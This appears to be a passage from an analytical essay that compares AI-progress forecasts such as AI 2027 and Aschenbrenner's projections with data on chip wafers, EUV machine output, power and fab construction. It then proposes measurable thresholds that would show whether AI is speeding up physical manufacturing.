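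AI 2027 has been one of the most accurate forecasts so far. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Counting from April 2025, that pace would bring superintelligence between spring 2028 and early 2029, and a million robots a month between mid-2029 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the scenario's dates were never its authors' median forecasts, which ranged from 2028 to 2035.

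The scenario's record so far is also mostly about software and revenue. Todd's main examples are test scores, company revenue and mathematics, none of which depends on a particular factory being built. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People who underestimated AI's abilities may therefore still be right about construction.

### Forecasts of chips, power and factories

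Aschenbrenner's physical forecasts for about 2026 can already be compared with rough estimates. His power forecast covers the chips shipped in one year and equals 5% of American electricity production.

| Quantity | Aschenbrenner's forecast | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment | About $500 billion | At least $650 billion |
| Power for the year's new chips | About 24 GW | At least 13 GW |
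| AI's share of TSMC's leading-edge wafers | About 25% | At least 20% |
| Largest data centre | About 1 GW | 1.2 GW planned in Abilene |

The estimates start from the 600,000 N3 wafers that AI companies were due to receive. Processors made from these wafers need about 13 GW of power, and a gigawatt of data centres costs about $50 billion. TSMC makes roughly three million leading-edge wafers a year. Counting AI chips made with older processes would raise all three estimates.

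Aschenbrenner's forecast was close on wafers, too low on investment and probably too high on power. His numbers imply about $21 billion per gigawatt, less than half the actual cost. Newer chips do much more computing per watt, so the total amount of computing may have met his forecast of "10s of millions" of H100 chips. But he expected power to be a tighter limit than chips, which was probably wrong for 2026.

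His forecast for 2030 is much harder to meet. That year's new chips would need about 485 GW, as much electricity as the United States produces. By Patel's count, there would be enough EUV machines to make only about 200 GW worth of chips.

Forecasts of physical supply can also be too low. In early 2026, Patel expected ASML to make about 100 EUV machines a year by 2030, but by July the company was planning for 110 in 2028.

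Other forecasts use regular industry statistics. In 2024, the industry association SEMI predicted that world chipmaking capacity would grow by 6% that year and 7% in 2025, according to TechPowerUp. It predicted that leading-edge capacity, meaning the 5-nanometre generation and newer, would grow by 13% in 2024. If AI greatly sped up fab construction, leading-edge capacity should eventually grow far faster than these rates.

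Chip factories have run both behind and ahead of their companies' schedules. Intel's Ohio fab has slipped from 2025 to 2030 or 2031, while TSMC's first Arizona fab started production slightly before its revised date. Samsung moved the groundbreaking for the last production line at its Pyeongtaek site from early 2027 to July 2026, according to Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*. A company can move up a groundbreaking much more easily than the start of production, so the production date is the better one for scoring forecasts.

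Nobody can yet score the IEA's outlook for data-centre electricity use, because it is for 2030.

### Which results would settle the disagreement?

In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the Samsung engineer lists five kinds of evidence that would change the engineer's mind:

- AI helps ASML go from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years.
- AI predicts a fab's yield accurately without test wafers.
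- AI finds a completely different kind of lithography that companies can quickly produce in large numbers.
- AI finds a way for concrete to reach full strength in hours instead of weeks.
- Somebody finds a past case in which automation removed the need for repeated physical trials in a complex industry, such as aerospace or pharmaceuticals.

The EUV test is the most useful because outsiders can count ASML's machines. By the estimate above, ASML could pass 200 machines within two years only with capable robots or far better use of existing buildings. The concrete test is the least useful because builders often continue before concrete reaches full strength.

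The EUV threshold in the next table comes from the engineer. The other thresholds are judgement calls, set well beyond current plans or the best recent projects.

| What to watch | Latest position | Result that would favour fast change |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | About 65 in 2026 | More than 200 a year within two years |
| Trial runs for a new chip process | 1 to 2 years | Less than 6 months |
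| TSMC's fifth Arizona fab | Broke ground in December 2026 | Volume production before mid-2028 |
| GE Vernova's gas turbines | About 20 GW a year, with 24 GW planned for 2028 | More than 30 GW in 2028 |
| Time to a signed grid agreement in the US | Median of more than 3 years | Median of less than 1 year |
| Humanoid robots | About 16,000 in 2025 | More than 1 million in 2028 |
| US electricity generation | About 5% growth in the decade to 2024 | 10% growth in one year |

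Grid agreements will probably get faster first, because AI can do most of the studies. Faster agreements alone would be weak evidence of faster construction. Rapid growth in total electricity generation would be much stronger evidence, since it requires turbines, transformers, lines and workers together.

Shorter waiting times can also mislead, because turbines would arrive sooner if AI companies cancelled half their orders, even if factories were no faster. Output therefore has to rise as well. Money could also produce some of these results without better engineering. If ASML passed 200 machines because customers had paid for new buildings years earlier, AI might have contributed little. AI would be a more likely explanation if ASML reached that number with the same floor space and about the same number of workers.

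Each test also needs a starting date, because slow growth in 2027 would not refute Cotra or AI 2027 if AI still couldn't do all the desk work by then. But suppose AI did all of it at ASML, Zeiss and TSMC for two years, with customers willing to pay for any expansion. If EUV output still only followed the old plan, and neither Zeiss nor ASML found a quicker way to expand, it would be hard to argue that engineering alone can end the chip shortage quickly, though robots might still end it later.
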